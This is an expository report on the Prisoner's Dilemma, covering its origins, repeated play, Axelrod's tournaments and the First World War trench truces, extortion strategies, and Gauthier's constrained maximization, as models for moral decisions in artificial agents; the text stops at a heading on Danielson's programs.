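# The Prisoner's Dilemma as a Model of Moral Decisions and Social Norms in Artificial Agents

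## The game and why it is used to study morality

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if neither does. Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, devised it in 1950. Economists have since used it to study price wars, political scientists to study arms races, and biologists to study how cooperation could evolve. Philosophers use it as the simplest model of a conflict between self-interest and morality. Artificial intelligence researchers also have a practical reason to use it. A game with two moves and four outcomes is easy to program, and it clearly shows what a program does when its own gain conflicts with the common good.

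### The prisoners and their choice

The game takes its name from a story about two prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. Each cares much more about going free than about what happens to the other. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each must choose without knowing what the other has chosen.

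Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (C), because it helps the accomplice, and confessing "defecting" (D). These labels describe how the players treat each other, not whether their choices are morally right; the bank's customers, for example, might well prefer that both robbers defect.

Each player has four possible payoffs. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets S, known as the "sucker's payoff". The matrix below uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where more is better. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

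| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any game with two such moves is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which matters when the players meet more than once. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns at exploiting each other than by cooperating every time. Here, cooperating for two rounds gives each player 6 points, while taking turns for two rounds gives each 4.

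If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so Row doesn't need to predict Column's move or even know Column's payoffs. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning holds for Column because the game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same moves and face the same payoffs.

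Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If both cooperate, either player can go from 3 points to 4 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Each then gets 1 point, when each would have had 3 if both had cooperated. A promise to cooperate would not help players who care only about their points, since each would still gain by breaking it.

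### An experiment first, a story second

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, wanted to know whether real people would settle on the Nash equilibrium. They persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play a game of this kind 100 times. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, mutual cooperation paid the first player 0.5 and the second 1, while mutual defection paid them 0 and 0.5. Each player would earn more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other did, but the first player cooperated 68 times and the second 78 times.

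The players' written comments help explain the pattern. The first player defected from time to time because he resented his smaller share, and the second retaliated on the next move. After one defection, the second player wrote, "The stinker." The game thus involved unequal shares and punishment from its first trial, although the symmetric matrix leaves out both.

John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, read a draft of the report and objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people make up one long game, so their cooperation did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round. He also doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

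The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker added the prisoners a little later, when he needed to explain the game to an audience at Stanford in May 1950. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces his one-page handout. In it, a man who confesses alone gets a reward of one unit and his partner pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one unit, and if neither does, both go free. Tucker called this "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "Prisoner's Dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

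### What philosophers saw in it

David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century, before anyone had written it as a payoff matrix. In his example, two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would gain if they harvested both fields together. But once the first farmer's harvest is in, he will have no selfish reason to return the help. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security".

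A second example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the moral side more clearly. Bill and Rose each have a cap but would rather have the other's. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both keep, each has 1, and if both give, each has 3. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 4. These are the payoffs in the matrix above. Whatever the other person does, cooperating therefore means giving up 1 point so that they gain 3.

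The Prisoner's Dilemma can be described as a choice between a small benefit to oneself and a larger benefit to the other player. Helping others at one's own expense is often admirable but leaves the helper worse off. In this game, however, two players who both help do better, by their own selfish standards, than two who both refuse. This gave philosophers a possible answer to the old question of why a self-interested person should accept moral limits. David Gauthier, who did the most to bring the game into moral philosophy, gave it a central place because each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by their own. The answer applies only to people who have something to offer each other, which seriously limits it as a theory of morality.

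Both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, so each has a reason to wish for mutual cooperation. But this does not give either player a reason to cooperate, because each still does better by defecting. Much of the later work tries to close this gap, and the oldest approach is to have the same players play the game again.

### Meeting again

A player who defects in a one-shot game cannot be punished for it later, because there is no next round. When the game is repeated, each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Whether this encourages cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

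Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. In the ninth, both know that the other will defect in the tenth whatever they do now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, leads two rational players to defect in every round.

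The logic is valid, but it needs strong assumptions. Each player must be sure that the other is rational, that the other is sure of this too, and so on through many layers. Each must also keep expecting a defection in the last round even after the other has cooperated for nine rounds. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt changes the result. If a player thinks there is some chance that the opponent cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. People behave more like this than like the players in the proof. In long games of known length, they play much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds.

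When the end is uncertain, unravelling has no last round to start from. Let δ (delta) be the probability that another round follows the present one. The same symbol can stand for a discount factor, the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now, and the mathematics is identical. Suppose the other player follows a rule that game theorists call Grim: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever. Cooperating in every round is then worth

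R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, since both players will defect from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the standard matrix this is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. A defector gains 1 point in the current round but loses 2 in every later round, because mutual defection gives each player 1 point instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. If δ is 1/2, cooperating is worth 6 points and defecting 5. If δ is 1/4, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 4.3. At the threshold, the players meet only one and a half times on average, so the expected future needed to sustain cooperation is surprisingly short. The threat is also believable, because once both players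 are defecting, neither gains by stopping.

Under Grim, a single mistaken defection ends cooperation permanently. The formula also shows only that cooperation *can* be an equilibrium, not that players will reach it. Permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium however large δ is. The folk theorem implies that almost any mixture of cooperation and defection can be sustained if the future matters enough. Theory alone does not determine which of these outcomes will occur, which is one reason the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s attracted so much attention.

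### Greed, fear and two related games

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two separate motives to defect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) call them greed and fear. Greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator, is present when T > R. Fear, the wish to avoid being exploited, is present when P > S. Removing one motive at a time produces two other famous games. The payoffs below come from the same paper, which uses the standard matrix for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A positive number in the greed or fear column means that the motive is present.

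| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | One cooperates, the other defects |

The story of the Stag Hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Neither wants to desert a partner who is going after the stag, so greed doesn't prevent cooperation, but each risks waiting for a partner who has gone after a hare. With the payoffs in the table, hunting stag is better only if the partner is more likely than not to do the same. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to match what the other does, and the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

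In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Swerving counts as cooperating. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worse than giving way, so a player who is certain the other will drive straight on should swerve. Writers on nuclear strategy have used the game to describe brinkmanship. In a milder setting it is called the Volunteer's Dilemma. Someone has to do an unpleasant job, each person would prefer that someone else did it, and the worst result is that nobody does. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) use that name in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which tests learning programs on all three games. The moral question in Chicken is who should give way or do the job, and the situation may not need everyone to cooperate.

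The distinction also helps explain how repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose δ is 1/2 and each player chooses at the start between Grim and permanent defection. Two Grim players get 6 points each, and two permanent defectors get 2 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 5 and the Grim player gets 1. Against a Grim player, Grim now earns more than defection (6 points rather than 5), so greed is no longer a reason to defect. Fear still is, because defection earns more against a permanent defector (2 points rather than 1). With only these two strategies, the repeated game is a Stag Hunt. A long future makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate, but players still can't be sure that their partner will.

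### Payoffs, utilities and norms

So far the points have stood for everything the players care about, which is why the story had to stipulate that Tanya and Cinque each care about their own freedom and hardly at all about each other. Real people often do care about each other, so it helps to distinguish material payoff from utility. The material payoff is what a player receives in points, money or years in prison, leaving moral concerns aside. Utility is a number representing everything an agent cares about in an outcome, including moral concerns.

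A player may feel so guilty about exploiting a cooperator that the 4 points she gains are worth only 2 to her. Her material payoffs are still those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but her utilities are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for exploiting, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, which is the order of a Stag Hunt. Two such players can cooperate in a single round without any threat if they trust each other. Researchers disagree about whether it is legitimate to include morality in the utilities this way. But anyone who reports that people or programs "cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma" needs to make clear whether the material payoffs or the utilities have that structure.

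A social norm, unlike private guilt, is a rule of behaviour that people in a group prefer to follow if they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. A farmer who helps with the harvest because everyone in the village does, and because the neighbours count on him, is following a norm. If he would help even in a village where nobody else did, he is acting on a personal principle. If he helps today only because he needs help tomorrow, he is acting out of self-interest. An observer cannot tell these motives apart until circumstances change, and the same difficulty arises with programs that cooperate.

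### What counts as an artificial agent

In this report, an artificial agent is any program that chooses a move. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule. In the psychological experiment *(Re)building Cooperation*, people played seven rounds against a computerised agent that cooperated first and then copied the participant's previous move, except in round four, when it always defected. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1. The programmer decides everything such an agent does, so it has norms only in the sense that the programmer wrote them into its rule.

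A learning program starts without a rule and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of these programs on a video game in which players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. An apple earned one point and a hit earned nothing, but the programs still learned to fire often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful. The designer chooses the reward, and the behaviour results from training, sometimes in ways the designer did not foresee. The reward is therefore a natural place to put a moral rule, as Tennant and colleagues do.

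The newest kind of agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which reads a description of the situation and writes out its choice. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), such models play the Prisoner's Dilemma under moral framings that include privacy protection and green production. Unlike the apple collectors, these models were trained on a great deal of human writing about promises, fairness and betrayal, much of it about this game. A language model may therefore cooperate because of the payoffs, the wording of the story, or an answer to the game that it learned in training.

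## Axelrod's tournaments and the trench warfare they were meant to explain

When players expect to meet again, either cooperation or defection can last, and the theory gives a player little advice about what to do. Around 1980 Axelrod, who taught at the University of Michigan, looked for advice by asking people to send him computer programs that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and running them against each other. He described the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and both tournaments in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), where he also used the results to explain why enemy soldiers in the First World War so often held their fire.

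### The two tournaments

The first tournament had fourteen entries. The entrants worked in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology, and most had published on game theory. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that cooperated at random half the time. Each match lasted exactly 200 moves, and the entrants knew this. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated earned 600 points each and two that always defected earned 200 each. Axelrod ran the tournament five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match, with no bonus for outscoring an opponent.

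Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average score of 504 and was also the simplest entry. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. Most entrants already knew that it had done well in a preliminary tournament, and many had tried to improve on it.

Axelrod then sent out a detailed analysis of the results and invited new entries, this time also advertising in journals for users of small computers. He received 62 programs from six countries. The contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. To stop programs from defecting just before the end, he kept the length of the matches secret. Anyone could submit tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

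### How tit for tat won without beating anyone

Tit for tat defects only after its opponent has defected, so it never defects more often than its opponent. It can draw or narrowly lose a match, but it cannot win one. An example is its match in the first tournament against Joss, a program that, like tit for tat, copied the opponent's last move, except that it defected one time in ten after the opponent had cooperated.

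| Moves | Tit for tat | Joss | Points for tit for tat | Points for Joss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | Defects on odd moves | Defects on even moves | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Defects | Defects | 176 | 176 |
| Total | | | 236 | 241 |

On move 6 Joss defected without provocation. Tit for tat copied this on move 7, when Joss was cooperating again, and Joss copied that defection on move 8. The two programs took turns defecting until move 25, when Joss made another random defection just as tit for tat was retaliating. From then on both defected on every move, each copying the other's previous defection.

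Joss beat tit for tat by five points, but both programs scored well under half of the 600 points that steady cooperation would have earned them. Joss did similarly badly against most of its opponents and finished twelfth of the fifteen programs. Tit for tat earned about 600 points against each of the other programs that never defected first, which more than made up for its narrow defeats. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint all the scores. By their count, a program called Feld outscored twelve opponents, more than any other entry did, but finished eleventh.

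Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It was nice, his term for never being the first to defect. In the first tournament, the eight nice programs took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. It was retaliatory, answering a defection at once. It was also forgiving, returning to cooperation as soon as the opponent did. The program that played Grim, which retaliates permanently, came only seventh among the eight nice ones. Finally, tit for tat was clear, so an opponent that adapted to the other side's play could easily learn that cooperating raised its own score.

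How much a program should forgive depended on the other programs in the tournament. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came twenty-fourth. One of its opponents, Tester, defected on the first move and, if the other program didn't retaliate, went on to defect on every other move. Because Tester never defected twice in a row, tit for two tats never retaliated against it.

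Exploiters such as Tester did not prosper either. Axelrod simulated later tournaments in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank according to its score. Harrington, the only program in the second tournament's top fifteen that was not nice, gained ground for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. As those died out, it lost its source of points, and by the thousandth generation it was gone too. Tit for tat was by then the most common program and was still growing.

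He also asked how cooperation could begin among players who always defect. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9. Over the whole game, two constant defectors earn 10 points each, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector earns 9. If a fraction p of a tit-for-tat newcomer's games are with other tit-for-tat players, the newcomer averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is above 1/21. A lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the defectors around it, but a small group does better than them if its members play just 5% of their games with each other.

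### Mistakes and generosity

The programs in these tournaments always made the move they intended. People and machines sometimes make errors, and tit for tat handles them badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move on rare occasions. A mistake during mutual cooperation starts the same alternation as in the match with Joss. In the standard matrix, where T is 4 instead of the 5 used in Axelrod's tournaments, each player then gets 4 and 0 points in turn, an average of 2 instead of 3. The next mistake ends the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. A mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Over a very long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation (3 points each), half in alternation (an average of 2) and a quarter in mutual defection (1 point each), so each player averages 2 points.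 Making mistakes rarer does not help, because all three patterns then last longer.

Axelrod saw the danger and suggested that it might be better to return "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". *Game Theory Calls Cooperation Into Question* (Singer, 2015) reports that generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, wins in simulations with random errors. Too much generosity, however, rewards constant defection. Suppose a player using the standard matrix (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) forgives each defection with probability q. An opponent who always defects gets 4 points when forgiven and 1 when not, an average of 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q. An opponent who always cooperates gets 3, so constant defection scores higher when q is greater than 2/3.

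### A different field, a different winner

Tit for tat's victories also depended on the other entries and on the format. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the winner of each group going to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit for tat won 11% of the time, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%. The individual scores suggest that this program gained points by defecting at the end of a match. It beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595, exactly the result if both cooperate for 198 moves and it then defects on the last two. Axelrod had counted such programs as nice. In a final made up mostly of nice programs, those few extra points decided the winner. The second tournament removed this advantage by keeping match lengths secret.

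The same article also ranks the programs by matches won, which puts tit for tat last. This objection is weaker, because counting wins turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a zero-sum game, and researchers studied it because real dealings are often not zero-sum.

The second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program played much like tit for tat, but it could break out of alternating defections and checked every 25 moves whether its opponent was playing at random. With different random numbers, Axelrod might well have announced a different winner. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original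 field had been especially favourable to tit for tat, and that several overlooked programs did well against more varied opponents.

### Extortion

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies that game theorists had missed for decades. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the algebra. A player using one responds only to the previous move, yet can fix a relation between the two players' long-run scores whatever the opponent does. Some of these strategies are extortionate.

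One extortionate strategy for the standard matrix, again with T = 4, cooperates with probability 0.8 after both players cooperated, 0.3 after only the extortioner did, 0.5 after only the opponent did, and 0 after both defected. Over a long game, the extortioner's average gain above the 1 point for mutual defection is always twice the opponent's. If the opponent always defects, both average 1 point. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in five out of seven rounds on average, so the opponent averages 2.14 points (five sevenths of 3) and the extortioner 3.29 (the same plus two sevenths of 4). The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner gains more. Tit for tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with a ratio of one to one.

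Extortion works on a single opponent who puts up with it, but two extortioners who meet soon reach mutual defection and stay there. Singer explains that this is why the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin saw generous strategies beat extortionate ones in an evolving population. When they later let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies, the temptation to defect could grow until cooperation collapsed. Christian Hilbe had people play against computers that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Many people refused to cooperate with the extortionate computers even though refusing lost them points, and the generous computers ended up with more points than the extortionate ones. Extortion depends on an opponent who cares only about points, and many of the people in Hilbe's experiment evidently cared about something else as well.

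### Strategies that machines found

A designer can also leave the choice of strategy to a learning algorithm. Axelrod tried this early on with a base set of only twelve strategies, according to *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). Harper, Knight and colleagues used a library of more than 170 in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Their algorithms repeatedly made small changes to a strategy and kept those that raised its total score against the library. The researchers then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with Axelrod's payoffs and 200 moves per match.

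Machine-trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit for tat never won. The best was a lookup table with 64 entries that chose each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Including the opening moves helped it identify the type of opponent. Extortionate strategies won many individual matches, but none was among the top fifteen scorers.

The trained strategies had practised on many of the opponents they later met, so their ranking shows how well a strategy can adapt to a known field. Like tit for tat, the best of them retaliated quickly and never defected first, but they also took advantage of weak opponents. The algorithm optimised only for points, so it kept niceness and exploitation where each raised the score.

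### From the computer to the trenches

Axelrod wanted his results to apply beyond computer tournaments, and his most famous example comes from the Western Front. Between major battles, soldiers in many places avoided harming the enemy as long as the enemy did the same. A British staff officer touring the trenches was astonished to see Germans walking about within rifle range while British soldiers ignored them. Commanders on both sides tried hard to stop these truces. Axelrod took his facts from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had studied the diaries, letters and memories of men from almost all of the 57 British divisions.

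In Axelrod's account, the players are two battalions of about a thousand men each, facing each other across one to four hundred yards. Each can shoot to kill or shoot to miss. A weaker enemy is less dangerous if headquarters orders an attack, so doing damage is better in the short run whatever the other side does. This gives T > R and P > S. Both battalions prefer mutual restraint to mutual killing, in which each loses men for little relative gain, so R > P. They also prefer steady restraint to taking turns at serious attacks. The game was repeated because the same units faced each other in the trenches for long periods, whereas in a mobile war it would have been played only once.

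Much of Ashworth's evidence fits this picture. Soldiers left the enemy's ration carts alone because their own were just as exposed. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, which showed the British what the snipers could do if they chose. When a battalion left the line, its men told their replacements about the local understandings.

The best evidence for this explanation is the way the truces ended. Headquarters could not tell whether a man was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. Then the generals began ordering raids on enemy trenches, which were hard to fake because they produced either prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked retaliation, the battalions no longer controlled how much force they used, and the truces broke down.

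Axelrod also found two things his theory had not led him to expect. Truces turned into rituals, as when a British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, and soldiers came to feel bound by them. After a sudden salvo interrupted one truce, a German climbed onto his parapet and shouted that he was very sorry, that he hoped no one was hurt, and that the Prussian artillery was to blame. Axelrod read this as moral regret, beyond any wish to avoid retaliation. He suggested that long cooperation had changed the soldiers' payoffs by making them care about each other.

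### Does the game explain the truces?

The philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, accept that many of these details are consistent with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but point out that the details are also consistent with the law of gravity. They argue that to explain the truces, the game would have to identify their causes, meaning factors that would have changed the outcome if they had been different.

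Soldiers commonly answered one shot with three, while tit for tat answers with one. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes would never break a truce, but breaches were common, and the truces survived only because the soldiers had ways of calming things down afterwards. Much of that calming came from moral feeling and ritual, neither of which is part of the game. If moral feeling changed the payoffs, as Axelrod proposed, the soldiers may have been playing a different game by the end. The three-for-one retaliation is the least damaging of these points to Axelrod's explanation, because it counts against tit for tat in particular, and he had shown that other retaliatory strategies can also keep cooperation stable.

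A more serious problem is that most of the front had no truce. Ashworth estimated that truces held about a quarter of the time. Repeated play makes both lasting cooperation and lasting defection possible, so it cannot explain why one stretch of trench was quiet and the next was not. Ashworth explained much of the difference by the type of unit. Truces arose almost entirely between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives.

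Treating each side as a single player is also doubtful. Northcott and Alexandrova point out that infantry and artillery on the same side wanted different things. Gunners sat well behind the line, where the enemy could hardly reach them, so they had less to gain from a truce. Infantrymen who wanted the enemy's guns to stop asked their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, hoping that the enemy's infantry would then complain to the enemy's gunners. That game has at least four players, and two of its important relations are between infantry and gunners in the same army. Axelrod knew about this tension and described infantrymen giving food to the artillery's observers to keep them friendly, but he left it out of the payoff matrix.

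Northcott and Alexandrova's main point about the payoffs is that Axelrod's case for them is brief and informal. They also cite two earlier critics, Joanne Gowa and Andrew Gelman, who thought it failed. Axelrod's own facts give some grounds for doubt. He says that killing the enemy helps a battalion because it will face a weaker opponent in the next big battle. But he also says that armies replaced their casualties, and that battalions changed places with those behind them about every eight days. The men who did the damage might never benefit from it, while the enemy could retaliate within minutes. If a battalion gained nothing by shooting at a peaceful enemy, then R was greater than T, and the situation was closer to a Stag Hunt. The soldiers would then have had no temptation to defect, and their problem would have been to trust each other.

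Even the breakdown of the truces only partly fits Axelrod's explanation. Raids destroyed some truces, but Ashworth describes others that ended because of tunnelling under enemy trenches or quarrels between front-line troops and other parts of their own army. And since three-quarters of the front was not at peace on average, the spread of raiding can explain only part of the fighting.

Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that Ashworth had already explained the truces without the game. They also argue that the game did not help anyone notice what mattered. The soldiers understood reciprocity well, and one of them wrote a short story, decades before the Prisoner's Dilemma was formulated, that shows he knew why raids threatened the peace. In the story, British troops who have been ordered to capture a prisoner offer the Germans money and a stray dog in return for a volunteer. The Germans decline,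 but they offer a newly dead body if the British will bury it decently. Headquarters receives the body, and the raid never takes place.

### What might be said for the game

Northcott and Alexandrova consider several defences of the model. One is that the game has been studied in thousands of laboratory experiments, but most of these test how friendship, personality or the wording of the instructions changes what people do, so they show how much the payoffs leave out. Another defence comes from economists who define a preference as whatever an agent chooses. On that definition, the model does not describe soldiers' feelings and so cannot be wrong about them. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that it still has to predict what the soldiers did, and that a history of the trenches without fear and trust would contain little.

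Northcott and Alexandrova allow that the game has set a useful agenda for research in a few cases, as a defender might argue, and that it made very clear how individual and common interests can diverge. But they find few explanations of real events in a literature of almost 16,000 articles. They also quote reviewers who could find hardly any case of animals known to face these payoffs, although game theorists often look to biology for successes.

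People might still use the game to decide what they *should* do, even if it does not explain what they did. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the advice is good only if the situation really is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The organiser of a computer tournament ensures this by setting the payoffs, but anyone who applies a lesson from the tournament to a war or a market has to show that it holds there too.

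Their criticism is strongest against Axelrod's claim to have explained how the truces began, why they lasted and why they ended. It is weaker against his narrower explanation of why such truces were common in the trenches of this war and rare in other wars. Armies can repay each other's restraint when they stay in place, but usually not when they are on the move. The soldiers already knew this, but Axelrod used the game to state the condition exactly, and it seems to be right.

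### Is reciprocity moral?

Axelrod asked whether tit for tat is a moral strategy as well as an effective one. The Golden Rule seems to recommend cooperating whatever the other player does. Axelrod objected that this rewards exploiters and leaves others to deal with them later. A player who reciprocates protects third parties by making exploitation unprofitable, and asks for no more than he is willing to give. But Axelrod admitted that an eye for an eye is rough justice and can keep a feud going for generations.

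Players who reciprocate can also harm others together. Two firms that keep their prices high, each trusting the other not to undercut it, are cooperating at their customers' expense. Axelrod gives a more troubling example, in which everyone has a blue or a green label, plays tit for tat with people of their own colour and always defects against the other colour. No one can do better by changing strategy alone. If 80 Greens and 20 Blues all deal with each other, then with the standard payoffs a Green averages about 2.6 points a round and a Blue about 1.4, because Blues deal with the other colour more often. Each group sees the other defect every time and concludes that it was right to do the same.

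A purely self-interested agent can play tit for tat, and has good reason to in a long enough game against other reciprocators. But it will cooperate only while it expects to keep dealing with them. Axelrod quotes a writer on finance who noticed that when a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers find reasons not to pay. They had dealt honestly with the manufacturer while they expected to need it again.

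Tit for tat ignores how many moves are left, so it cooperates on the last move with any partner who cooperated on the move before. A self-interested player who knew when the game would end would instead cooperate for 198 moves and then defect on the last two, as Tideman and Chieruzzi's program apparently did.

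## Programs with moral dispositions: Gauthier and Danielson

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma or on the last move of a repeated one. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that such a player can still have a reason to become the kind of agent who cooperates. Morality could then be generated "as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice", in Gauthier's words as quoted by Margaret Moore.

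### Choosing what kind of player to be

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always makes the move that earns it more points, so it defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with players it expects to cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. Both care only about their own points, and neither disposition changes the payoffs in the matrix.

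In a population of straightforward and constrained maximizers, the constrained maximizers do better if everyone is transparent, meaning that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. If a share p of the population are constrained maximizers, each of them averages 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1 from everybody. The argument for straightforward maximization treats other people's moves as fixed. Against someone who cooperates, a straightforward maximizer gets 4 and a constrained maximizer gets 3, and against someone who defects, both get 1. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes how Gauthier sets an argument of this kind against a rival one and rejects it for transparent agents. Constrained maximizers do not cooperate with someone they can see is going to defect, so a transparent straightforward maximizer in this population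 never earns 4.

Real people are not transparent. Gauthier assumed only that they are "translucent", so that others can read them better than chance. Suppose that each player misreads the other's disposition with probability e, independently of the other player's errors. In the standard matrix, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, so a player's expected payoff is

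1 + 3 × (chance that the other cooperates) − (chance that she cooperates herself).

Two constrained maximizers each cooperate with probability 1 − e and so expect 3 − 2e. A constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one cooperates by mistake with probability e. She expects 1 − e and he expects 1 + 3e. Two straightforward maximizers get 1 each. The averages are

constrained: p(3 − 2e) + (1 − p)(1 − e) = 1 + 2p − e − pe

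straightforward: p(1 + 3e) + (1 − p) = 1 + 3pe.

The constrained average is higher when p(2 − 4e) > e, which for e below 1/2 means

p > e/(2 − 4e).

| Error rate e | Constrained average when p = 1/2 | Straightforward average when p = 1/2 | Share of constrained maximizers above which constraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.15 | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 16.7% |
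| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.60 | Never pays |

With an error rate between 0 and 40% in reading others, constrained and straightforward maximization each do better than the other once common enough, so the choice between them is a Stag Hunt. A lone constrained maximizer among straightforward ones gains nothing and loses a point whenever she misreads someone. Gauthier's argument therefore gives people a reason to be constrained where enough others already are, but it doesn't explain how the first few could have gained from being constrained.

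### Danielson's programs

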